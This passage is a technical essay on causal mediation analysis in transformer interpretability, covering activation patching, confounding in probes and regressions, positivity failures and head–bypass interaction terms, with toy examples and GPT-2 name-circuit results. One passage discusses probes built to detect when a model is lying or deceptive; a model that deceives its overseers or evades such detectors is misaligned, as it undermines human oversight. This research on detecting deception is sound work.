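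Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that whatever a head reads from the residual stream also reaches later layers by another route, just as pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. They conclude that the transformer's design "guarantees this condition for every mediator", and that the effect along the chosen path then "cannot be recovered from standard interventional experiments".

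"Standard interventional experiments" must exclude patching, because otherwise many published interpretability results would be measurements of something that cannot be measured. A toy layer shows why patching is different. Suppose the stream carries a single number x, the head outputs 2x, and the outcome is the square of their sum, so that Y = (x + 2x)² in an ordinary run. The number x is a recanting witness because it affects the outcome both through the head and around it. Now consider two sets of two sentences, each sentence with a clean and a corrupted version.

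| Sentence | x, corrupted | x, clean | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a')) | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, first | 1 | 2 | 36 | (2 + 2)² = 16 | 20 |
| Set 1, second | 2 | 3 | 81 | (3 + 4)² = 49 | 32 |
| Set 2, first | 1 | 3 | 81 | (3 + 2)² = 25 | 56 |
| Set 2, second | 2 | 2 | 36 | (2 + 4)² = 36 | 0 |

The average NIE is 26 in the first set and 28 in the second. Suppose a researcher could use each sentence only once, in either version, as a doctor can give a patient only one treatment. In both sets, x is equally often 1 or 2 on the corrupted version, and equally often 2 or 3 on the clean version. Setting the head's output to a chosen number m would not distinguish the sets, because the clean outcome is then equally often (2 + m)² or (3 + m)² in both. Every such experiment gives the same results for the two sets, so the researcher could not tell whether the effect is 26 or 28. A researcher who assumed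 cross-world independence would combine the two distributions as if they were unrelated and get 27, which is wrong for both sets.

We would learn even less from recorded runs without any intervention. The head's output is always 4 or 6 on the clean sentences, but it is 2 on half the corrupted ones. Positivity therefore fails, because the identification formula requires an average over clean runs where the output is 2, and there are none.

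A researcher who can patch the head can measure the last two columns of the table directly. Running both versions of the same sentence shows which clean value belongs with which corrupted value, which supplies the missing joint distribution of x(a) and x(a'). Likewise, anyone who could observe each AZT patient both with and without the drug would see which patients catch pneumonia in each case, and could tell the two populations apart.

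With a recanting witness, data from separate groups do not determine the indirect effect, even if researchers have measured every variable. The proof by Avin and colleagues considers only experiments in which no unit receives both treatments. It therefore does not rule out computing the effect by running the same unit under both treatments and carrying a value from one run to the other.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues carry out this computation themselves. They write the outcome as Φ(r, h), where r is what the bypass adds to the stream and h is the head's output, and use a prime for values from the corrupted prompt. Four passes through the model then give every combination:

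Y(a) = Φ(r, h), Y(a, M(a')) = Φ(r, h')

Y(a', M(a)) = Φ(r', h), Y(a') = Φ(r', h')

They also prove that denoising, Φ(r', h) − Φ(r', h'), equals the effect along the paths through the head when everything on the bypass keeps its corrupted value. This is a path-specific effect in the sense of Avin and colleagues, and it can be computed exactly by running the model. Their introduction cites the recanting witness as a reason to suspect that the NIE does not isolate one component's contribution. The suspicion is well founded, but their proofs show that the head and its bypass interact, and this interaction would remain in a system where every variable was known.

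The phrase "for every mediator" also needs a qualification. It covers heads, MLPs and learned features, the mediators that interpretability researchers usually study, but not the entire residual stream after some layer, at every token position. No path from input to output bypasses that mediator, so patching it from the corrupted run into the clean run reproduces the corrupted output, and the indirect effect equals the total effect. Geiger and colleagues call such a variable a complete mediator and show that it corresponds to a simple chain from input to mediator to output. But this effect doesn't identify which component was responsible, since the mediator includes the contributions of all earlier components.

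### What remains once the effect is exact

In the toy layer, noising the head on the first sentence of set 1 gives an NIE of 20, while denoising it gives (1 + 4)² − (1 + 2)² = 16. Both numbers are exact. They differ because the head's output has a larger effect when the stream beside it carries a 2 than when the stream carries a 1, not because of a hidden variable. A researcher who knows all four outcomes can calculate the size of this interaction, but the outcomes don't determine how much of it to credit to the head.

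Even when every indirect effect is known exactly, an explanation can be non-identifiable, meaning that several explanations fit the network's behaviour equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that common interpretability questions have no unique answer, even though a network is "fully accessible" and arbitrary interventions are possible. The paper distinguishes a causal query, such as what the network would output if someone forced an activation to a certain value, from an explanation, which is a simpler model that should answer many such queries. Intervening on the network answers each query. But if either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", a circuit containing one and a circuit containing the other may reproduce the behaviour equally well. Measuring the same effects more precisely would not decide between them, though a wider range of interventions might.

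Generalising beyond the prompts tested is an ordinary statistical problem. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* notes that the network's state becomes random only when someone samples the inputs and interventions. A confidence interval around an average NIE therefore reflects how much the effect varies across prompts and how many prompts the researchers ran, but not whether those prompts were a poor choice for the claim.

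Intervening directly on the network makes the no-unobserved-confounding assumption unnecessary for measuring one quantity, the change in output when a given component's value on one prompt is replaced with its value on another. Claims that a component mediates a behaviour usually go beyond this quantity or rest on evidence other than such a replacement, and they can go wrong in the following ways.

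| Source of trouble | How it can mislead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations used without intervention | Shared upstream causes make a component and the output correlate | A head and the answer both respond to the same earlier head |
| Prompts that differ in more than the concept | The effect belongs to everything that changed between the prompts | Substituting three unrelated names removes the repeated name as well as the answer |
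| Interaction with the bypass | The size of the effect depends on which prompt supplies the rest of the run | For the name task in GPT-2 medium, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the heads' NIEs and PIEs |
| Redundancy | Other components make up for the patched one, so its effect looks small | In the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, McGrath and colleagues found that later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit |
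| Units that are not the variable named in the claim | The patch changes a vector, while the claim is about a concept | A head's output may carry a name together with its position in the sentence |

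## Confounding in estimates from recorded activations and uncontrolled prompts

Patching needs a separate run for every component and every pair of prompts. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, needed between 227 and 346 passes per example, depending on the model, to search medical vision-language models for the heads behind two kinds of diagnostic error. One ordinary pass records every component, so researchers often work from recordings alone. They correlate activations with the output, rank components by how strongly they respond, regress the output on an activation, or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from an activation. None of these methods overwrites the component, so whatever drives it may also drive the output by another route.

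### A component that does nothing

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how far wrong a recording can lead. The treatment A is 1 for a clean prompt and 0 for a corrupted one. The prompts also differ in other ways, and the early layers compute two features of them, U and V, which might be the formality of the sentence and its length. Each feature is equally often −1 or 1, so each has variance 1, and both are independent of A and of each other. The component M adds up all three, while the output depends only on U:

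M = A + U + V

Y = 2U

Nothing in the network takes M as input, so M has no effect on Y. Suppose a researcher runs many prompts and records A, M and Y, but not U or V. There are four kinds of clean run.

| U (not recorded) | V (not recorded) | M | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The output averages 2 where M is 3, 0 where M is 1, and −2 where M is −1, so each extra unit of M goes with one extra unit of Y. The corrupted runs have the same slope, with every value of M lower by one. A regression of Y on M and A therefore fits

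predicted Y = M − A

Changing the prompt from corrupted to clean raises M by 1, and the coefficient of M is 1, so the estimated indirect effect is +1. The estimated direct effect is −1, the coefficient of A.

Patching gives 0 for both, because neither overwriting M nor changing A alters 2U. The regression's two errors cancel, so its estimate of the total effect, 0, is correct. But a researcher who trusted the two separate estimates would report that M promotes the answer and that the rest of the network suppresses it equally strongly. More prompts would not help, since the estimate would only converge on +1. A probe on M would mislead in the same way. It could correctly predict whether Y is 2 or −2 on 75% of prompts, because M's value leaves only one possible Y on half of them and guessing would be right on half of the rest.

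### The size of the bias

For a linear system with an independently assigned treatment, write

M = αA + ε_M

Y = τA + βM + ε_Y

where α, β and τ are the true effects. The ε terms don't contradict the earlier point that a network has no unmeasured influences once the prompt is fixed. They stand for everything else about the prompts that reaches the component or the output, and they vary because the prompts do. Among runs with the same A, only ε_M makes M vary, so the slope of Y on M is

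β + Cov(ε_M, ε_Y) / Var(ε_M)

The true indirect effect is αβ and the true direct effect is τ. The regression gives

estimated indirect effect = αβ + α × Cov(ε_M, ε_Y) / Var(ε_M)

estimated direct effect = τ − α × Cov(ε_M, ε_Y) / Var(ε_M)

In the toy network, α is 1, β and τ are 0, the covariance of U + V with 2U is 2, and the variance of U + V is 2, so the bias is 1. Sensitivity analyses express the strength of confounding as the correlation between the two ε terms, which is about 0.71 here.

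The bias can also hide a real effect, as in the newscast experiment. If the output were M − 2U, raising M by 1 would raise the output by 1, but the covariance would be −2 and the estimated slope would be 0.

Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version that does not need straight lines. They assume that an outcome is the sum of a function of X, such as a brain scan, and a function of Z, such as the patient's sex. A network that learns to predict the outcome from X alone then learns

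f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X]

The second term is the part of Z's effect that X can predict. For example, if social factors lead men to misuse alcohol more often than women, a network trained on brain scans will assign a higher risk of misuse to any brain that looks male. Pfeuffer and colleagues study bias in what a whole network learns about the world, but the same arithmetic applies to a regression on one of its components. In the toy network, the true function of M is zero and the best prediction of 2U from M and A is M − A, so the fitted equation consists entirely of bias.

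The bias vanishes only when the component carries no information about the other influences on the output. A transformer component will rarely meet this condition, because the residual stream it takes its input from also passes directly to later layers.

### Recorded patterns and interventions compared

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, consider a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. Earlier layers might encode another concept that affects both those activations and the refusal, in which case the activations could predict refusal without influencing it. On Pearl's "causal ladder", which they use, the recordings support a claim of association, but showing that the activations influence refusal requires intervening on the layer.

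Recordings can suggest a mechanism where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a test on BERT, a language model, with its trained weights replaced by random ones. A probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative. Random weights turn different words into different activations, and the words also determine the sentiment, so the text is a common cause of the activations and the sentiment. The probe's accuracy therefore can't show that a network computes sentiment or uses it.

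Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, compared recordings with interventions in trained latent reasoning models, which feed their internal vectors back in as "thoughts" instead of writing out their reasoning. Earlier researchers had decoded the thoughts of one such model, Coconut, as it searched for a route through a graph. The thoughts seemed to hold several candidate steps at once and then settle on the right one, much like a breadth-first search. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that received fixed, learned thought tokens and fed nothing back. When they removed Coconut's thoughts altogether, its accuracy on the graph task went from 98.0% to 97.8%, well within the margin of error.

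Aswal and colleagues also patched clean thoughts into corrupted runs, because a drop in accuracy could understate the thoughts' influence if another part of the network compensated for them. On the graph task, patching the thoughts recovered none of the clean behaviour, but patching the prompt positions recovered much of it. The prompt, which describes the graph, probably shapes both the thoughts and the answer, and the model probably does not need the thoughts to produce the answer.

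The thoughts did matter on arithmetic problems, where removing them cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. But readability was still a poor guide to their importance. The control model's thoughts contained correct intermediate results more often than those of CODI, another latent reasoning model, yet removing the thoughts lowered the control's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and CODI's by 16.2.

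Rankings of individual components have the same weakness. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares two ways of ranking neurons. The first sorts each neuron's activations into eight bins and calculates how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about whether a prompt belongs to the class under study. The second suppresses the neuron and measures how much the model's probability for the right answer falls. The paper notes that the rankings can disagree because the first method doesn't use the model's predictions. In the toy network, with the sign of Y as the label, the first method would give M a score of half a bit, out of a maximum of one, and the second would give it zero.

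Zhu and colleagues state the problem formally for attention heads. In their medical models, a misleading sentence in the prompt can override a correct reading of an image. They show that the average output at a given head activation equals the causal effect of that activation plus a bias, which arises when a common cause drives both the head and the error. Possible common causes include overlapping words and ambiguous images. They call the common cause unobserved, but "unlabelled" would be more accurate, because both examples are properties of inputs the researcher already has. In one of their models, suppressing six heads chosen by intervention reduced the share of cases in which the model followed the misleading sentence from 44.6% to 14.4%, compared with 40.8% for randomly chosen heads. This is good evidence that the six heads matter, but measuring how much the bias distorts a ranking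 in practice would require comparing them with the heads that activate most strongly.

*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) uses a regression like the toy network's to test whether two properties of a model's attention account for the damage from edits to its weights. It adds the two properties to the regression and checks whether the coefficient of the edit shrinks. The paper treats any shrinkage as a descriptive check, notes that "neither mediator is randomized", and assigns no causal percentage to either mediator. This caution is right because, in the toy network, adding M to a regression of Y on A moves the coefficient of A from 0 to −1, although M has no effect.

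Such caution may be uncommon. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions its causal claims need, though six discussed them in part. They chose the ten deliberately, so the count is weak evidence about the field. They also report that none of a further 30 papers had such a section, but their coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would be unlikely to reveal one.

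### Adjusting for upstream causes

Researchers who study people often adjust for measured common causes. This also works in the toy network if the researcher records U. Among prompts with the same A and U, M still varies because V varies, but Y stays the same. The estimated effect of M is therefore 0, which is correct.

In a real network, a researcher would not know in advance that U is the feature to adjust for. The software can record everything upstream of M, but adjusting for all of it would leave no variation in M to compare. The network computes M from its inputs by a fixed rule, so once A, U and V are fixed, M can take only one value, and no two prompts that agree on all three differ in M. This is a failure of positivity, and more data cannot repair it. In studies of people, unmeasured influences leave some variation in the mediator even after researchers adjust for everything they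 know. A network lacks this remaining variation because it is deterministic, which is also why patching is exact.

Adjusting for U alone succeeds because V affects M but reaches the output by no other route. V then shifts M much as random assignment would. Suppose instead that V also affects the output directly, with strength c:

Y = 2U + cV

M still does nothing, but the regression now gives the following estimates of its effect.

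| c | No adjustment | Adjusting for U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

When c is greater than 2, adjusting for U makes the estimate worse, even though U is a confounder. The adjustment removes U's contribution to M, so M varies only with V, which is the stronger confounder at these values of c.

A shared residual stream makes it unlikely that c is exactly zero, because V would have to be a feature that this head reads and nothing else uses. Recordings alone can't establish that c is zero. A researcher could check by changing V, keeping the head's output fixed, and seeing whether the model's output changes, but a researcher who can do that can also patch the head and doesn't need the adjustment.

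The toy network is also simpler than a transformer because changing its prompt from corrupted to clean does not change U or V. In a transformer, the prompt affects nearly every upstream activation, so measuring them all would not be enough, as with pneumonia in the AZT example.

Researchers who estimate the effects of texts on readers face a milder form of the dilemma. To isolate the effect of a review's positive tone, for example, they have to adjust for the rest of the text, which they usually summarise as a vector. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) describes a trade-off between fidelity and overlap. A long, dense vector captures more of what influences the reader, but it also makes texts with the property under study easier to distinguish from texts without it, so fewer comparable texts remain.

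Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, show a limit on the share of texts that remain comparable. If R is the lowest possible error rate for predicting the treatment from the vector, then at most a fraction R/t of the texts have a probability of treatment, given the vector, between t and 1 − t. For example, if a classifier can identify positive reviews from their vectors with an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of the reviews have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. If the vector determines the treatment exactly, no reviews have a probability in that range.

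Neubrander and colleagues recommend removing the words that define the treatment, such as "loved" and "hated", before computing the vector. They advise against erasing everything that predicts the treatment, because confounders predict it too. Deleting those words has no obvious counterpart for a network component, because the upstream state determines M through the same features that may also be confounders.

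Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, tested whether a better summary can ease the trade-off. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a small number of active features from a large learned set. Zhong and colleagues simulated a treatment and an outcome for real newsgroup posts, making both depend on whether a post was about computers and setting the true effect of the treatment on the outcome to 2.

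| Method | Bias | Share of treated posts kept |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.153 | All |
| Regression-based adjustment for the full text vector | 0.187 | No matching |
| Matching on all autoencoder features | 0.036 | 0.29% |
| Matching on selected autoencoder features | 0.031 | 15.25% |

Adjusting for the dense vector was worse than not adjusting at all. Matching on every autoencoder feature removed most of the bias but discarded more than 99% of the treated posts. Matching only on features that helped predict the treatment kept far more treated posts and left a similar bias, but the confidence intervals contained the true effect in 65% of simulations, compared with 91% when matching on every feature. The results were mixed when Zhong and colleagues used several overlapping topics as the confounder, which is closer to real text.

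Even a partial failure of positivity can make effect estimates inaccurate. Pfeuffer and colleagues show that the squared error in an estimated effect can be up to 1/(1 − ρ²) times the squared error of the fitted model, where ρ is the strongest correlation between any function of X and any function of the variables adjusted for. This factor is about 5 when ρ is 0.9 and about 50 when ρ is 0.99.

Instead of adjusting for a known confounder, some methods remove the correlation with it after fitting the model. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that this generally leaves some of the bias, as in the toy network. The regression attributes M − A, which is U + V, to the component. Subtracting the part that U predicts leaves V, so the component still seems to contribute. Including U in the regression with M gives the correct answer, 0. Pfeuffer and colleagues therefore refit a network's last layer with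 the confounders as extra inputs. On brain scans with deliberately induced confounding, this restored predictive performance nearly to that of a model trained on unconfounded data. The method requires measured confounders and assumes that their effects add to those of the scan.

### When the prompts differ in more than the treatment

Patching protects against common causes inside the network, but not against a poor choice of prompts. Suppose the treatment D is whether a prompt contains an insult, and T is its topic, 1 for politics and 0 for cookery. One head responds only to the topic, and the toxicity of the reply depends on both:

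M = T

Y = D + M

If the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the insult, patching the head gives an indirect effect of 0. If the clean prompt is an insult about politics and the corrupted prompt is a polite remark about cookery, the effect is 1. That value is exact, but the head carried one unit of difference because the topic changed. If 40% of the pairs differ in topic in this way and the rest match in topic, the average indirect effect is 0.4, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the head detects insults.

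Lin and colleagues distinguish two effects of a property of text. The natural effect includes the effects of whatever usually comes with the property, such as the humour that often accompanies optimism in film scripts. The isolated effect is the difference in outcome between texts with and without the property when the rest of the text has the same distribution in both groups. Someone deciding whether to filter out insulting prompts may want the natural effect, but a claim that a head responds to insults is about the isolated effect.

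The simplest way to isolate a property is to write matched prompts. Zhu and colleagues compared each misleading prompt with one that had the same image and question but no conflicting text, so the topic could not differ between them. Matching is harder with prompts collected from the internet, because an insult there rarely has a polite counterpart. Statistical weighting is an alternative in such cases, and an early study of toxic language tried it.

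### Topic as a confounder of toxicity

Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) tested the hypothesis that a few units in a language model are responsible for its harmful outputs, known as the localisation hypothesis, in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*. They were concerned that some topics, such as politics, attract more toxic language. A unit that responds to politics would then be active during many toxic replies even if it did not contribute to their toxicity. In their causal graph, the prompt is the treatment, the activation of one MLP is the mediator, the toxicity of the reply is the outcome, and the topic influences both the prompt and the toxicity.

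They did not patch anything. For two prompts q and q', they wanted the average toxicity that q would produce if the MLP had the activation that goes with q'. They estimated it from ordinary runs by weighting the replies. If n is the recorded activation, x is the topic and f stands for a probability density, Bayes' rule reduces the weight for a run on q to

[f(n | q', x) / f(n | q, x)] × [f(q) / f(q | x)]

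The first factor is large when the activation recorded on q is more typical of q'. The second corrects for prompts that are more common in some topics than in others. Fotouhi and colleagues averaged the resulting indirect effects over many pairs of prompts.

Estimating such densities directly gives a few runs very large weights. Fotouhi and colleagues instead used entropy balancing, which finds the most even set of weights that removes the correlation between the prompts and the variables being balanced. They computed one set of weights that balanced topic alone and another that balanced topic and activation together, then took ratios of the two. They capped the most extreme 5% of values at each end.

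The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments that tend to provoke toxic completions. Two models completed them, and GPT-4 labelled the completions.

| | Bloomz 1B7 | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| Toxic replies in each topic cluster | 8.7%, 6.6%, 7.5% | 5.9%, 4.8%, 5.0% |
| MLPs tested | 25 | 33 |
| Numbers in each MLP's activation | 1,536 | 3,072 |

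To define topics, Fotouhi and colleagues turned each prompt into a vector of 768 numbers with another language model, RoBERTa, and sorted the vectors into three clusters. They then reduced the prompt vectors and the activations to 25 dimensions. Without adjustment for topic, some MLPs had much larger indirect effects than others. Adjusting for topic shrank these differences in both models, especially in Bloomz. They conclude that toxicity is less localised than it appears without the adjustment.

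The question was worth asking, but the evidence for this answer is weak. Three clusters are a coarse measure of topic, and they barely differ in toxicity. If they are equally large, they account for about 0.1% of the variation in the toxicity labels for Bloomz, and less for Phi-3-mini. Omitting such a weak cause would usually produce little bias, so either the indirect effects were tiny, or part of the flattening came from the weighting rather than from removing the influence of topic.

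Positivity is a more basic difficulty. Apart from any randomness in sampling the reply, a network produces one activation for each prompt, so the activation recorded on q would almost never occur on q'. The first factor in the weight should then be zero for nearly every pair. Fotouhi and colleagues recognise that this may violate positivity, and they reduced the dimensions to alleviate the problem. Reducing thousands of numbers to 25 makes different prompts look more alike and the weights usable, but the estimate then depends on what information the reduction keeps. The clusters add a similar problem because Fotouhi and colleagues computed them from the prompts. A prompt in one cluster can therefore never occur with the topic of another, yet the average includes pairs from different clusters.

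The causal graph is also questionable. It has an arrow from topic to toxicity that does not pass through the prompt, but information about the topic reaches a language model only through the prompt. Fixing the complete prompt also fixes the topic, so no such arrow can exist. The graph makes sense if the treatment is a summary of the prompt and the topic stands for something the summary leaves out, but then a different summary could give a different degree of localisation.

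An intervention could test the conclusion. If the adjusted ranking is better, switching off its top MLPs should reduce toxicity more than switching off the top MLPs in the unadjusted ranking. Fotouhi and colleagues did not mask the units they identified, but left this to future work.

### Prompts that separate two explanations

More recent work on probes addresses the problem during data collection. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained to detect from a model's activations whether a statement is true. If every training example comes from a context in which the model answers honestly, the true answer is always the same as the answer the model is about to give, which the paper calls "perfect aliasing". A probe could learn either one and score equally well, and weighting cannot help because the data contain no example in which the two differ. This is another failure of positivity,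 but researchers can fix it by collecting different prompts. The paper recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts where labelled examples exist, and varying the symbol that stands for each answer so that the probe cannot succeed by tracking the symbol.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applies the same idea to probes for lying. It finds that existing detectors responded to features that merely accompany lies, and introduces training data in which those features no longer correlate with the label. Some examples instruct the model to give the opposite of the correct answer to an elementary question, so that answering falsely no longer means disobeying. Such a design can remove only confounders that researchers have already thought of. It also improves what a probe detects, but does not show that the model uses the detected feature.

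## The bypass and the interaction term

Patching a component on prompts that differ only in the property under study avoids the confounding that affects recordings and uncontrolled prompts. But the resulting score still depends on more than that component, because later layers process its output together with whatever the bypass carries. The same output can therefore have a large effect in one run and almost none in another.

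### Four passes, three parts

As before, r is what the bypass adds to the residual stream, h is the head's output, Φ is the outcome the later layers compute from them, and a prime marks values from the corrupted prompt. Noising compares two runs in which the bypass carries r. Denoising compares two runs in which it carries r':

NIE = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h')

PIE = Φ(r', h) − Φ(r', h')

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between them the interaction term:

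INT = NIE − PIE = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h') − Φ(r', h) + Φ(r', h')

So NIE = PIE + INT, and the usual four passes are enough to compute all three. The total effect divides in a similar way, with the pure direct effect (PDE), Φ(r, h') − Φ(r', h'), as its third part. When PIE, PDE and INT are added together, everything cancels except Φ(r, h) − Φ(r', h'), which gives

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

In the earlier toy layer, Y = (x + 2x)² and the head outputs 2x. For the first sentence, x is 2 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. The head's NIE is 20 and its PIE is 16, so the INT, which is the difference between them, is 4. The outcome is 16 when the corrupted head output is patched into the clean run and 9 in the corrupted run, so the PDE is 7. The PIE, PDE and INT add up to the total effect of 27.

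Even simpler cases show how far the two indirect effects can diverge. Suppose the mediator M and the bypass B both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt.

| Outcome | Y(a) | Y(a', M(a)) | Y(a, M(a')) | Y(a') | TE | PIE | NIE | PDE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(M, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| M × B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

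With max(M, B), either input is enough to produce the outcome, so restoring M restores it fully, but removing M changes nothing because B is still there. With M × B, the outcome needs both inputs, so removing M eliminates it and restoring M alone has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as OR and AND gates. A researcher who only noises will miss the inputs to an OR gate, and one who only denoises will miss the inputs to an AND gate.

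The table also shows why the total effect needs a third part. In the OR case, the PIE and PDE add up to 2, twice the total effect, and the INT of −1 corrects the double counting. In the AND case, the PIE and PDE are both zero although the total effect is 1. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example of this from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug treats a disease by activating a protein and then attacking the disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone.

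If the total effect is split into only two parts, one of them has to include the interaction. In the sum NIE + PDE, the interaction is part of the indirect effect. In Pearl's 2001 theorem, the total effect is the indirect effect (here the PIE) minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from a to a', so the interaction is part of the direct effect instead.

Epidemiologists call the same four-outcome contrast the mediated interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes it as the change in the treatment's effect when the mediator moves from M(a') to M(a). For a network, this is how much the head changes the effect of the bypass. The formula treats the head and the bypass alike, so the interaction is equally how much the bypass changes the effect of the head, and it cannot be attributed to the head alone.

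Interaction and confounding can each occur without the other. Confounding makes an estimate differ from the causal quantity a researcher wants, and patching prevents this. Interaction is a property of the function the network computes, and it remains when every variable is known. The earlier network with M = A + U + V and Y = 2U has no interaction because it is linear, but a regression on recordings estimates the effect of M as 1 instead of 0. The max(M, B) network has no unobserved variable, but the INT is −1.

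### What makes the interaction large or small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is a product of three things: the change in the head's output, the change in the bypass, and the average curvature of the later computation. Curvature here means how quickly the slope of the outcome changes as the residual stream changes. In symbols,

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M = h − h' and δ_B = r − r'. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome with respect to the stream, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs.

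We can see why by moving the head's output gradually from h' to h and adding up the slope of the outcome along the way. The sum is the PIE with the bypass at r' and the NIE with the bypass at r. The two can differ only if moving the bypass changes the slope, and the second derivative measures that change. In the toy layer, the outcome is the square of the stream, so its second derivative is 2 everywhere. The head's output changes by 2 and the bypass by 1, so the INT is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, as before.

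In a transformer, both changes are vectors, and only curvature that links their directions contributes to the INT. The proof also shows that the size of the INT is at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature anywhere in the parallelogram. A head's INT can be far below this limit if the head's output moves in a direction that later layers treat almost linearly.

The interaction is zero if the head has the same output on both prompts, or if the bypass does. It is also zero if the later layers respond to the two changes additively, as they would if the outcome were a linear function of the stream. Transformers are nonlinear in many places, including the softmax in each attention head, the MLPs, and the final rescaling, which divides each contribution by a number that depends on the whole stream. These functions are all smooth in GPT-2, so the curvature formula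 applies. max(M, B) has a kink where its second derivative does not exist, but the four-pass formula still gives its INT.

If curvature comes from later layers, heads near the output should interact less. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures for the name task fit this. In GPT-2 small, only one MLP and the final rescaling come after a last-layer head, and the three last-layer heads in the name circuit have INTs of 0.002, 0.015 and 0.021. Heads two layers earlier have INTs as large as 2.28 in absolute value. The comparison is only suggestive, because the heads also have different functions.

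The interaction depends on the choice of prompts as well as on the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds when it receives both words. If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the head's output has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. The head's PIE is zero, but its NIE is large. If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel", the neuron receives "Peace" in both runs. Restoring the head's output then restores the answer, the PIE equals the NIE, and the interaction is zero.

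### Two rankings of the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked how often the two effects disagree by computing both for every attention head on several tasks and correlating the rankings. For subject–verb agreement, in which a model must choose the verb form that matches a singular or plural subject, the rank correlation was 0.996, so noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically. For the name task with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and, as mentioned earlier, 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

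A rank correlation weights the order of the many heads with almost no effect as heavily as the order of the few important ones, so a low value could partly reflect unimportant heads swapping ranks. The results for individual heads are better evidence. They come from 1,000 pairs of prompts on GPT-2 small, with the prompts in each pair sharing a sentence template but using different names. The table gives average effects in logits and, in brackets, each head's rank among all 144 heads, from most positive to most negative.

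| Head (layer.head) | Role in the name circuit | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
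| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 (143) | −0.828 (143) | 0.021 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues find three patterns in these figures, which largely follow the roles that Wang and colleagues had given the heads earlier.

The INT is negative in the pattern they call backup compensation. All three name movers show it, as do most of the backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues found by disabling the name movers and looking for heads that then contributed. Head 9.9 is the most extreme case. Denoising puts its clean output, which carries "Mary", into a run about Alice, Bob and Charlie. "Mary" is not in that text, so no other head can copy it, and the patch raises the logit difference by 2.575. Noising removes the same output from a run in which "Mary" is in the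 text and other heads can copy it, and the logit difference falls by only 0.294. Noising head 9.6 raises the logit difference by 0.473, so the rest of the model more than makes up for the loss. Someone who used only noising would conclude that this name mover harms the task.

Context-dependent heads have a PIE near zero and a positive INT. Most of them are early heads that detect the repeated name: the duplicate token, previous token and induction heads. The S-inhibition heads, which use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name, behave similarly. These heads have large effects in the clean run. Restoring their signal about a repeated name in the corrupted run has almost no effect, because the corrupted prompt repeats no name. Head 8.6 has the highest NIE of any head but ranks 133rd by PIE.

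The two negative name movers, which push against the right answer, are the heads that show the harmful pattern. Their PIE is negative and their INT is positive, so the clean bypass reduces the damage. For head 11.10, the reduction is so small that only its negative PIE clearly distinguishes it.

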